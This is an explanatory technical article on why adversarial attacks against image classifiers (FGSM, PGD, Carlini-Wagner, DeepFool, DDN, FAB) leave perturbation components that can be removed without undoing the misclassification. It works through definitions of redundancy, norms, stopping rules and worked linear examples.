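# Redundant perturbations in adversarial examples: why attacks leave removable noise behind

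## What makes part of an adversarial perturbation redundant?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give it the wrong label. For an image, the perturbation is the difference between the altered values and the original ones. Researchers usually try to keep it small, and they often use its size to measure how robust the classifier is. Yet many attacks make redundant changes, which can be undone while the classifier still gives the same wrong label. A change that is redundant while the others are in place may become necessary once another is removed.

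### Classifiers, attacks and norms

An image classifier takes as input a list of numbers called features, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A grey-scale picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 features. A colour picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 3,072 features. From these the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and its predicted label is the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the predicted label.

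The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004, and credits two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, with discovering in 2013 that gradient optimisation finds them efficiently. The gradient gives, for each feature, the direction and rate at which a small change would move the scores. A targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, such as 4 for an image of a 9, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard untargeted attacks as strictly weaker and don't consider them further.

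The adversarial label is the wrong label that the classifier gives under attack. The margin is that label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The attack succeeds as long as the margin is positive.

Four norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. Suppose an image has only four features, and the attack changes them by 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0. The L0 norm is the number of changed features, here 2. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4. If we restore only the first feature to its original value, L0 falls from 2 to 1 and L2 from 0.5 to 0.4, while L-infinity stays at 0.4. How much removing redundant changes shrinks a perturbation therefore depends heavily on the norm. None of the four perfectly measures what a person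 would notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede about the three they use (all but L1).

Attacks also differ in how they treat the norm. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers more than 100 attack implementations, describes a trade-off in which a more confident misclassification tends to need a larger perturbation. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker sets a limit in advance, for instance that no feature may change by more than 8/255 of its range, and the attack looks for the worst error within that limit, with no preference for smaller perturbations. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification. The two types are awkward to compare. *σ-zero* (2024), which presents a minimum-norm attack for L0, compares it with fixed-budget attacks by discarding every perturbation that exceeds the budget. Unneeded changes are unsurprising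 after a fixed-budget attack, but after a minimum-norm attack they are a sign that the search ended before finding the smallest perturbation.

### The test for a single feature

*Method for Improving Quality of Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen, Do Minh and colleagues, 2022) defines redundancy one feature at a time. The perturbation β of a changed feature in an adversarial example x′ is redundant if and only if the network gives x′ and x′ − β the same label. Subtracting β restores that feature to its original value. The paper applies the definition to two small, older networks, LeNet-5 and AlexNet, but the definition isn't specific to them. The test takes one run of the network per feature and requires the original image, which the attacker has and a defender normally lacks.

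A changed feature is redundant when restoring its original value leaves the margin above zero. This can be true even of a change that contributes a good deal to the attack, as long as the other changes are enough without it. It is also true of changes that have no effect and of changes that work against the attack, where restoring the original value increases the margin. Only some of these redundant changes are noise in the everyday sense.

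### Why redundant features do not add up

Suppose an attack changes two features, and each change raises the margin by 1. On the clean image the margin is −0.5, so the classifier does not give the adversarial label. With both changes the margin is 1.5, and the attack succeeds. Restoring either feature lowers the margin to 0.5, which is still positive, so both features are redundant by the definition. Restoring both returns the margin to −0.5 and the attack fails, so only one of the two changes can be removed.

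The number of individually redundant features can be close to the number that can be removed together, or much larger. If 100 features each raise the margin by 1 from a clean value of −0.5, all 100 are redundant and 99 can be removed together. If the clean value is −50.5, all 100 are still redundant, because the full margin is 49.5 and restoring any one feature lowers it by only 1, but at least 51 of the changes have to stay. A count of redundant features therefore doesn't estimate how much an attacker could remove. Nguyen and colleagues in effect allow for this by using the single-feature test to learn which features look removable, then checking the label again after restoring features together.

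The remaining distinctions are easier to see when the features contribute unequally. Suppose the clean margin is −1 and an attack changes three features, A, B and C, which add 1.2, 0.7 and 0.7 to the margin.

| Features left changed | Margin | Adversarial label kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.6 | yes |
| A, B | 0.9 | yes |
| A, C | 0.9 | yes |
| B, C | 0.4 | yes |
| A | 0.2 | yes |
| B | −0.3 | no |
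| C | −0.3 | no |
| none | −1.0 | no |

Features A, B and C are all redundant, because the attack still succeeds if any one of them is restored to its original value. A jointly removable set is a set of changes that can all be undone together without making the attack fail. B and C form such a set, unlike A and B. An irreducible perturbation is one in which no single changed feature can be restored without making the attack fail. There are two here, A alone and the pair B and C. Which one a procedure reaches depends on the order in which it restores features. If it restores A first, it ends with the pair, but if it starts with B, it can then restore C and end with A alone.

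An irreducible perturbation is not necessarily the smallest one that flips the label. Which of the two irreducible perturbations is smaller depends on the norm. Suppose the attack changed A by 0.9 and B and C by 0.3 each. Changing A alone is smaller in L0, because it changes one feature instead of two, but changing B and C is smaller in L2, at about 0.42 against 0.9. The smallest perturbation may not be in the table at all, because restoring features only selects among changes the attack has already made, at the values it gave them. If A's effect is proportional to its change, changing A by anything above 0.75 would have flipped the label. A fourth feature, which the attack never touched, might also flip it with a change of 0.2.

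Software engineers had met much the same problem two decades earlier. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe delta debugging, which starts from a set of changes that makes a program fail and discards those the failure does not need. They call a set minimal if no smaller part of it still produces the failure. Confirming this by testing alone means trying every subset, and an MNIST digit with all 784 features changed has about 10^236 of them. So they settle for 1-minimality, where no single change can be removed. This is the counterpart of an irreducible perturbation, and 784 tests are enough to confirm it. *WDD* (2024), a later paper on delta debugging, repeats the reason for the compromise: finding the globally smallest failing input is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Carlini and Wagner similarly say that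 their L0 attack finds a "minimal (but possibly not minimum)" set of pixels.

An irreducible perturbation may still contain two features that can be restored to their original values together but not individually. Suppose that perturbing feature C alone gives a margin of 0.5, that also perturbing either A or B lowers the margin to −0.3, and that perturbing all three gives 0.2. Starting from all three, restoring A or B alone makes the margin negative and breaks the attack, but restoring both raises the margin to 0.5 and strengthens it. This cannot happen when the features' effects are additive, because each restoration in an irreducible perturbation then lowers the margin by at least its full value, and two restorations lower it by at least twice that.

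*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how nearly effects add up in real networks, using attacks that change only a few pixels. On 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet classifiers, it compares the effect on the margin of swapping one changed pixel for another with the sum of the separate effects of adding the new pixel and dropping the old one. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00, so additivity is a fair first approximation for pairs of pixels in a sparse perturbation. The measurement does not establish whether the approximation holds when several hundred features are restored at once after an attack that changed the whole image.

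Research on formal explanations of classifiers has its own versions of these terms. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) distinguishes adversarial examples that are subset-minimal (no smaller part of the changed set would suffice) from those that are cardinality-minimal (no other sufficient set has fewer features). *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) ties L0 adversarial examples to contrastive explanations, which are subset-minimal sets of features that can change the prediction if allowed to vary. The features in a contrastive explanation may take any value, whereas restoration keeps every remaining change at the value the attack gave it. A feature that may vary may also keep its original value, so adding features to a set can never make it worse, and the problem in the previous example disappears. Free values also make smaller sets possible. In the table, B and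 C are irreducible at their present values, but if B could move further and add 1.1 to the margin instead of 0.7, C could be restored. Moving B further would be re-optimisation rather than removal, and re-optimisation can reach perturbations that removal cannot.

### Redundant for which model, which label and which unit?

The image alone doesn't show whether a change is redundant, because the margin depends on the network and its weights. Another network trained on the same pictures computes different scores, so a change that was redundant against the original target may be necessary against the other network.

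Whether a feature counts as redundant also depends on how the test treats the label. Nguyen and colleagues require the example to keep the same wrong label, while a more lenient test requires only that the label stay wrong. Suppose a picture of a cat has been altered to read as a dog, and restoring one feature leaves the scores at 2.3 for fox, 2.0 for dog and 1.5 for cat. The feature is redundant by the lenient test because the classifier is still wrong, but not by the strict test, because the label is no longer dog. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses the lenient test for an untargeted attack on networks whose units exchange discrete pulses. It restores changed pixels in order of their estimated influence, weakest first, and calls "redundant" all those that can be restored before the image stops being adversarial. Every feature that passes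 the strict test also passes the lenient one, but some pass only the lenient one, so percentages from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

Some authors use "redundant" even more loosely. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) calls perturbations redundant because deleting a random half of them hardly restores a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy is measured over a whole collection of images, so it can stay low while some images recover and others change from one wrong label to another.

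Whether part of a perturbation is redundant can also depend on the unit of removal. If the two features in the earlier example are the red and green values of one pixel, each is redundant by itself, but the pixel as a whole is not. The same can happen with patches of neighbouring pixels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs, while an earlier L0 attack that they discuss counts each colour channel separately. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers a choice between single elements, pixels and larger groups.

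Removing a frequency band departs further from the single-feature test. A perturbation, like any image, is a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and one can remove all the waves in a given range. Doing so shifts nearly every pixel a little, mostly to values that match neither the original image nor the one the attack produced. The L2 norm of the perturbation falls, but the number of changed features may not, and could rise if the attack left part of the image unchanged.

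## What do the attacks minimise, and where do they stop?

An attack goes through many altered images and returns one of them. That image's margin depends on the attack's objective, which sets the trade-off between a larger margin and a smaller change, and on the rule that ends the search. Nguyen and colleagues reported redundant changes after all three attacks they tried, including two that penalise distance, box-constrained L-BFGS and adversarial transformation networks. The third, the fast gradient sign method, only keeps the norm of the change within a limit.

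*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why a fixed-budget attack solves an easier problem than a minimum-norm attack. If a step takes the perturbation δ past the limit ε on its norm, the fixed-budget attack can move it back to the nearest point inside the limit. A minimum-norm attack has to keep the label wrong, and it has no similarly simple way to return to the region where the classifier is wrong. The early minimum-norm attacks therefore replaced this requirement with a classification loss, added to the distance they were minimising.

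### Distance plus a penalty

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the image x′ closest to the original x in L2 that the network would give a target label t. They replaced this with a problem that an optimiser can handle:

minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖² + loss(x′, t), with every feature of x′ between 0 and 1.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to t. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation routine, and "box-constrained" means that the values in x′ must stay between 0 and 1. A large weight c keeps x′ close to x, perhaps so close that the attack fails, while a small c allows a bigger change in exchange for a lower loss. The attack runs the routine with several values of c and keeps the successful x′ closest to x. Szegedy and colleagues note that this method would give the exact solution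 if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a neural network's loss generally isn't.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows. With two classes and a margin m, it equals ln(1 + e^−m), which is 0.69 at the boundary, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. For a given trade-off constant c, the attack settles where a slightly larger perturbation would raise the size penalty by as much as it lowers the loss term, and that point can lie well past the boundary. The final margin depends on how finely the attack searches for c.

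Adversarial transformation networks, which Baluja and Fischer introduced in 2017, move the optimisation from the image to a second network. The attacker trains an autoencoder, here a network that takes in an image and puts out an altered image of the same size, and can then attack any new picture in a single pass. Nguyen and colleagues give the training objective as

(1 − φ) · L2(x, x′) + φ · L2(M(x′), r),

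where φ is a weight, M(x′) is the list of probabilities that the attacked classifier computes for the altered image, and r is the list the attacker wants. To build r, the attacker takes the probabilities for the original image, raises the target's to α times the largest of them, with α above 1, and rescales the list to sum to 1. If the classifier's output matched r exactly, the margin would be ln α, or about 0.4 for α = 1.5. The original design thus aims at a fixed and fairly modest margin.

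In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues instead used cross-entropy for the second term and dropped the re-ranking. This presumably made the target label itself the goal, so that the loss again kept falling as the margin grew. In both versions, the autoencoder learns weights that do well on average over its training images and doesn't tune the result to each image, so some images end up with more margin than they need and others fail.

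### Attacks that only respect a limit

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ loss(x, y)).

Here y is the true label and ∇ loss is the gradient of its loss with respect to the features. The targeted version subtracts the gradient of the target's loss instead. If the loss were linear and each feature could move by at most ε, the loss would rise most when every feature moved by ε in whichever direction raises it. A feature with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large gradient. The only features that don't change are those with a gradient of exactly zero and those already at the end of their range, such as a black pixel that the step would darken.

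FGSM doesn't check whether the label has changed, so the margin it leaves depends on how far ε exceeds the amount needed to change it. Suppose each of the 784 features of an MNIST digit adds 0.05 to the margin per unit of change, and the clean margin is −3. If the margin rose linearly, an ε of 0.077 would reach the boundary, and an ε of 0.25 would give a margin of 6.8. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a surplus of this kind in the original experiments, where a maxout network, a classifier design of that period, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a single image, that confidence implies a margin of at least ln(0.976/0.024), or about 3.7.

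An attacker can reduce the excess perturbation in FGSM by searching for the smallest ε that works. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the result may still not be minimal, because the search only moves along one sign vector. Carlini and Wagner ran this search on their small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with randomly chosen target labels. They found an ε that produced the target label for only 42% of the MNIST digits and 51% of the CIFAR-10 images.

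Kurakin and colleagues' iterated version takes many smaller steps of size α, computes a new gradient at each one, and clips the total change to each feature to ±ε. In the same tests it succeeded every time. Its average L-infinity norm on MNIST was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the FGSM attacks that worked and 0.16 for Carlini and Wagner's own L-infinity attack. On CIFAR-10 its average was within 0.001 of theirs. Rerunning a fixed-budget attack with ever smaller limits makes it, in effect, a minimum-norm attack for L-infinity.

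Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses nearly the same update. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write it as

δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇ loss(x + δ, y))),

where P moves the perturbation to the nearest point within the limit. For L-infinity, this is the same clipping as before. In its simplest form PGD starts from the original image, though evaluators often repeat it from random points nearby. The objective is to make the loss as high as possible within the limit, and as Doldo and colleagues observe, cross-entropy is at its maximum when the network predicts some wrong label with maximal confidence. Once the label is wrong, then, each further step still tries to widen the margin.

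### Stopping early

How long PGD keeps running after it succeeds depends largely on the software. Doldo and colleagues report that the standard PGD implementations in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, don't check for an adversarial example along the way, so they always run the full number of iterations. The long-standing recommendation for evaluations is 1,000 iterations or more. Yet PGD needed a median of only three to fool an undefended ResNet50, a common ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and steps a quarter of that size. For a typical image on that network, about 997 of 1,000 iterations would come after the attack had already succeeded. But on networks trained to resist attacks, a few images take thousands of iterations.

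Stopping at the first wrong label limits the surplus to what the last step adds, because the margin was zero or negative before that step. Suppose the clean margin is −2 and each step of ε/4 adds 0.9. The attack succeeds at the third step with a margin of 0.7, while a fourth step would have reached the limit of ε with a margin of 1.6. Stopping early also lowers the L-infinity norm here, from ε to 3ε/4. It doesn't lower the number of changed features, because a single signed step already changes nearly all of them. Doldo and colleagues examined gradients from PGD runs that had begun to repeat themselves and found that every entry was nonzero.

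Changing the loss is another way to limit the surplus. In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) solve the fixed-budget problem with a general-purpose optimiser. They cap the margin in the objective at 0.01, since any value from zero upwards already counts as success. They added the cap because the optimiser otherwise kept raising the loss and was slow to satisfy the norm limit. They cap cross-entropy at 10 for the same reason, but this cap is much looser. With ten classes, any cross-entropy above ln 10 (about 2.3) already guarantees misclassification.

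### A loss with a floor

Carlini and Wagner built a floor into a minimum-norm attack. Their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(−m(x′), −κ),

where m is the margin. (The weight c now sits on the classification term, so a larger c favours success, the reverse of its role in L-BFGS.) While the margin is below κ, raising it lowers the objective. Once it reaches κ, the second term is constant and only the distance is left to reduce. This confidence parameter κ is zero in their main experiments. People raise it when they want a surplus, for example so that the image also fools other networks.

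The attack sets each feature of x′ to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts w without any constraint. It uses binary search to find the smallest value of c that succeeds. In the tests that compared different losses, it ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values of c.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of the floor. Suppose the margin is −1 on the original image and rises by 10 per unit of change, so the smallest successful change is 0.1. A straight line is plausible because Carlini and Wagner found, on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, that the target's score varied almost linearly between the original and the adversarial image, with correlations above 0.9. The table gives the change that minimises squared distance plus weighted loss, and the margin there.

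| Weight on the loss | Cross-entropy | Floor at κ = 0 | Floor at κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.033 (margin −0.67) | 0.05 (−0.5) | 0.05 (−0.5) |
| 0.04 | 0.10 (0) | 0.10 (0) | 0.20 (1) |
| 0.2 | 0.22 (1.24) | 0.10 (0) | 0.20 (1) |
| 1 | 0.36 (2.57) | 0.10 (0) | 0.20 (1) |

With cross-entropy, the attack stops exactly at the boundary for only one weight, and any larger weight overshoots it. With the floor at κ = 0, every weight from 0.02 up gives the smallest change.

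In real networks, when c is too large, the first steps of the optimisation lower the loss as fast as possible, even if that adds a lot of distance, and the search can settle in a poor local minimum. To avoid such minima, Carlini and Wagner restart from random points no farther from the original image than the best example found so far. They also use binary search to look for the smallest successful c, which gave a distance within 5% of that for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The best c differs widely from image to image, from 2^−11 to 2^5 on MNIST in Rony and colleagues' runs. Of the seven losses that Carlini and Wagner compared, cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst, and the best and worst differed by a factor of about three.

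Their L-infinity attack needs a different penalty, because the norm depends only on the largest change. When they penalised the norm directly, the optimiser lowered one feature while another grew, then swapped. They instead penalise whatever part of each change exceeds a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes fit below τ, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and runs again, and it ends when they no longer fit. A change below τ costs nothing, so the objective gives no reason to make it smaller, let alone to restore the feature. This is a minimum-norm attack that, for most features, behaves like one with a preset limit. (Their L0 attack calls the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels.)

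### Attacks that aim for the boundary

*DeepFool* (2015) treats the network as linear at each step and has no weight to tune. If the margin of some wrong label is −a and its gradient is g, the shortest L2 change that would bring that margin to zero is (a/‖g‖²) · g, with length a/‖g‖. DeepFool computes this length for the wrong labels, moves towards the nearest boundary, and repeats with fresh gradients until the label changes. A step that lands exactly on the boundary wouldn't change the label, so the method adds a small overshoot. If the margin were linear, overshooting by a fraction η would leave a margin of ηa, so a 2% overshoot from a clean margin of −1 would leave a margin of 0.02.

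An attack can stop close to the decision boundary and still leave a large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compared DeepFool with their own attack on whichever wrong label was easiest to reach. The average L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations was 2.11 against 1.36 on MNIST, 0.85 against 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and 0.91 against 0.32 on Inception v3, a larger ImageNet network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attribute the gap to DeepFool taking each step from the current image, with no pull back towards the original, and stopping at the first misclassified point. As a result, it often reaches the boundary farther from the original than necessary.

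Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an attack by Rony and colleagues, keeps running after it first finds an adversarial image. It uses the gradient of the cross-entropy only to choose the perturbation's direction, and sets the length separately. At each step, DDN multiplies the permitted L2 norm by 1 − γ if the current image is adversarial and by 1 + γ if it isn't. It then rescales the perturbation to that norm and clips the features to their valid range. Near the boundary, the image alternates between the two sides, and each pair of steps multiplies the norm by 1 − γ², or 0.9975 if γ is 0.05. At the end, DDN returns the adversarial image with the lowest norm. Although it uses cross-entropy, it doesn't build up the surplus seen with L-BFGS, because every success leads to a smaller norm. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet pictures took under ten minutes, against more than 35 hours for the Carlini and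 Wagner attack. Fast Minimum-Norm, published in 2021, extends the growing and shrinking limit to the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and adjusts it in smaller steps as the run goes on.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein keeps DeepFool's linear approximation and adds a pull towards the original image, which DeepFool lacks. It works for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. At each step it finds the points on the estimated boundary nearest to the current image and to the original, and moves to a weighted average of those two points. It overshoots slightly to make sure it crosses the boundary, by a factor of 1.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Whenever the image is misclassified, it scales the whole perturbation down to 90% of its size and continues from there.

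FAB deliberately overshoots, so its best image usually has some margin to spare, and a final search removes most of it. The search estimates where the margin crosses zero on the line between the original and the adversarial image. If the margin is −1 at the original and 0.3 at the adversarial image, FAB undoes 0.3/1.3 of the perturbation, or 23%. It repeats the calculation three times, each time replacing one end of the line with the new point, depending on that point's label. The search shrinks every feature's change by the same proportion, which lowers the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. It leaves L0 unchanged because no feature returns to its original value.

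These additions lower accuracy under attack from 56.1% with DeepFool to 35.6% with FAB using 100 restarts, averaged over six small MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five L2 limits. The difference comes from images that had an adversarial example within the limit, but for which DeepFool's perturbation was too large.

### Rounding to 8-bit values

Image files store each feature as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most attacks treat it as continuous. On a scale from 0 to 1, saving the attacked image rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 1/255, a shift of at most 1/510, or about 0.002. Because the original image's features are already multiples of 1/255, rounding removes any change smaller than 1/510 and slightly alters the size of larger ones.

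Rounding can raise or lower the margin. If each of the 3,072 features in a CIFAR-10 picture affects the margin by 0.1 per unit of change, rounding would lower the margin by about 0.6 if every error worked against the attack. Errors in random directions mostly cancel, so the typical shift would be nearer 0.006. Neither shift matters much to an attack with a margin of 3 or 4, but even the smaller one can undo an attack that ended just past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner observe that rounding rarely affects the success of FGSM with an ε of 0.1, but they could not ignore it for their own much smaller perturbations. They round at the end and, if the attack no longer works, change one pixel value at a time until it does, which never failed in their tests. Rony and colleagues suggest rounding inside the loop, so that each check of the label applies to an image that can be saved without further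 rounding. PGD often avoids the issue, because if ε and the step size are both whole multiples of 1/255 and the run starts from the original image, every pixel value it produces is already valid.

### Which attacks are still in use

Of these attacks, PGD has the best-documented current use. Doldo and colleagues (2025) describe it as one of the de facto methods for evaluating robustness in computer vision, with L-infinity as the predominant norm. They also report that on ImageNet, plain PGD typically comes within one percentage point of the robust accuracy that RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, obtains with an ensemble of attacks that needs more computation. FAB is still used in ensembles of this kind, and Croce and Hein had already used it in one to test more than 50 defended classifiers. FGSM is still used as a simple baseline, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025),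 which covers attacks on image datasets, has a section on it.

Box-constrained L-BFGS and adversarial transformation networks are now mostly of historical interest, but Nguyen and colleagues measured removable noise on both, and on FGSM. They left Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool to future work. All three attacks they measured can stop after doing much less to reduce the norm than DDN or FAB does.

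## Why can features be restored at the point where an attack stops?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the redundant changes they found to local minima. Because neural networks are non-linear, an attack that minimises an objective built on one can get stuck in a local minimum with a larger perturbation than it needs, even if the objective penalises distance. They add that the objective would be smaller without the redundant changes. The paper uses both claims to motivate its removal method but tests neither. Its experiments record success rates, norms and running times, but not the value of any attack's objective.

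FGSM casts doubt on the idea that attacks leave redundant changes because they get stuck while searching for the smallest perturbation. It takes only one step, so it has no search to get stuck in, yet its examples also contained redundant changes. Croce and Hein do note that finding the smallest perturbation is a non-convex problem, and NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers.

### Redundancy in a linear classifier

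In a linear classifier, the search for the smallest perturbation has no misleading local minima. If redundant changes still appear there, something else must cause them. Consider an invented classifier with four features and the margin

m = −5 + 4δ₁ + 3δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄,

where δ₁ to δ₄ are the changes to the features. The clean margin is −5. A sign step of size 1 changes every feature by 1 and gives a margin of +5. Restoring a feature then lowers the margin by its weight, so any features whose weights sum to less than 5 can go together. Each of the four is redundant, and the second and fourth form a jointly removable set, as do the third and fourth.

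The smallest L2 perturbation for the same classifier changes each feature in proportion to its weight: (0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17). Its length is 0.91, compared with 2 for the sign step, and it ends exactly on the boundary, where the margin is zero. Restoring a single feature lowers the margin by 2.67, 1.5, 0.67 or 0.17, depending on the feature, so restoring any of them undoes the attack. The perturbation is therefore irreducible, even though it changes all four features.

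In practice, an attack has to go slightly past the boundary. If it stretches this perturbation by 2%, the margin is 0.1 and every feature is still necessary. At 5%, the margin is 0.25 and the fourth feature becomes redundant. With more features, a much smaller overshoot is enough to make features redundant. Suppose 784 features have equal weight and the attack overshoots by 2%. Each feature then supplies only about 0.13% of the rise in the margin, so any one of them can be restored without undoing the attack. The attack therefore fails the single-feature test on every feature, although at most 15 features can be restored together.

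Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, found this kind of waste in a real linear model, a logistic regression that separates MNIST 3s from 7s. The model's weights are close to zero in a border a few pixels wide around the digit, where the pictures hardly differ, but FGSM moves those pixels as far as any others. They then replaced the gradient's sign with the gradient itself, multiplied by 100 and clipped to the same limit of 0.25 per pixel. Pixels with large weights still moved the full distance, while pixels with tiny weights moved less. The model's error was 58.9%, against 59.1% with FGSM, and the average L2 distortion fell from 4.57% to 4.00%. About an eighth of FGSM's distortion therefore added almost nothing to the error, in a model with no bad local minima. The experiment doesn't give a count of redundant features, because they didn't restore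 pixels one at a time.

### What a true minimum rules out

Suppose an attack on a non-linear network has reached a local minimum of the perturbation's L1 or L2 norm among the images with the adversarial label. (A smallest perturbation exists only if a tie between two labels counts as success, as it does in Croce and Hein's definition.) Nguyen and colleagues don't consider the consequences, which follow from the definition of a local minimum alone.

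If an attack stops at a local minimum, restoring a feature can keep the adversarial label only if the image leaves the adversarial region and re-enters it as the feature's change shrinks to zero. Shrinking any feature's change lowers the norm, because in any Lp norm with a finite p of at least 1, every change adds to the total. If a slightly smaller perturbation still produced the adversarial label, it would be a better solution nearby, and the attack would not be at a local minimum. So the image must leave the adversarial region as soon as the change starts to shrink.

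Here is an invented case where that happens. Two features are both 0 in the original image, so they can only increase, and the margin is

m = −1 + δ₁ + |δ₂ − 0.5|.

In one example, the local-minimum explanation is exactly right. A network computes an absolute value with two ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, and its clean margin is −0.5. The perturbation (0.75, 0.75) brings the margin to zero and is a local minimum of the L2 norm, with a length of 1.06. Returning the second feature to its original value first lowers the margin to −0.25 at the kink, where δ₂ = 0.5, and then raises it through zero to +0.25. The attack can then reduce the first change to 0.5, which gives the true smallest perturbation, at less than half the original length.

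This depends on the kink. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and its scores are linear within each one. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes an attack that solves the problem in one region at a time. If the region meets the decision boundary, its best point lies on the boundary, with no surplus margin. By the argument above, restoring a feature from that point can preserve the label only if it moves the image into a different region.

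Some real networks have adversarial regions that an image can leave and re-enter. Training a network on FGSM examples sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists FGSM but not multi-step attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports this for a version of ResNet-18 after 13 passes through the training data. Two passes later, a small step in the FGSM direction fooled the network more effectively than a large one. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same distortion, in which a model withstands the largest permitted perturbation but fails against a smaller one. For such networks, shrinking a perturbation can turn a correct label into a wrong one. But these networks have a known training fault, and the experiments scaled all the features together instead of restoring one.

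Re-entry seems to be less common in ordinary networks. On their small networks, Carlini and Wagner found that the target's score changed almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) relies on earlier findings that the decision boundaries of modern networks curve little, on average, around real images. In the pixel-swap experiments described earlier, separate effects on the margin were nearly additive. These results suggest that re-entry is a minor cause, but they don't show how often it occurs, because none of the measurements followed a single feature back to its original value.

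### Why L-infinity and L0 are different

The argument fails for L-infinity because shrinking one change usually doesn't lower the norm. In the four-feature classifier, the smallest L-infinity perturbation changes every feature by 0.5. Shrinking only the first change leaves the other three at 0.5, so the norm stays the same, and we can't use minimality to rule out that the smaller perturbation also works. In this example it doesn't work, because every weight is positive. But if we add a fifth feature with a weight of zero, the attack can change it by up to 0.5 in either direction without affecting the norm or the margin, so that feature is redundant even at a global minimum.

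*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves a general version. At a local L-infinity minimum where the margin has a gradient, any feature that has changed by less than the maximum must have a gradient of zero. Otherwise the attack could change that feature slightly more without raising the maximum, then use the extra margin to shrink all the largest changes at once. The proof ignores the limits on pixel values, which can also keep a change below the maximum. A zero gradient means that small changes to the feature have almost no effect on the margin, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack will still succeed if the feature is fully restored.

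Being a local minimum means little for L0. A small step can't return a substantially changed feature to its original value, so it can't lower the number of changed features. Every successful perturbation with some surplus margin is therefore a local minimum with respect to small steps, however many features it changes. The useful test is whether the perturbation is irreducible.

### The minimum of a penalised objective

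The argument about true minima doesn't cover L-BFGS, which minimises a weighted sum of distance and loss. Take the linear classifier again and let the attack minimise

‖δ‖² + 4 · ln(1 + e^−m),

which is squared distance plus two-class cross-entropy, with a weight of 4 on the loss. The objective is convex, so it has a single minimum and no optimiser can get stuck elsewhere. That minimum is at (0.94, 0.70, 0.47, 0.23), with a margin of 2.02. Restoring the third feature costs 0.94 of the margin and restoring the fourth costs 0.23, so the attack still succeeds without either. It solved its own problem perfectly, and half of its changes are removable.

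Features can be restored because the loss keeps falling after the label has changed. If the loss instead stops falling at the boundary, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal solution for a suitable weight. The argument about true minima then applies, so an attack that reaches the optimum leaves no features that can be restored unless the path re-enters the adversarial region.

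The same example contradicts the claim that removing redundant changes makes the attack's objective smaller. Restoring the third and fourth features lowers the squared distance from 1.64 to 1.37 but raises the weighted loss from 0.50 to 1.42, so the objective, which is their sum, rises from 2.14 to 2.79. It could not have fallen, because the starting point was its global minimum.

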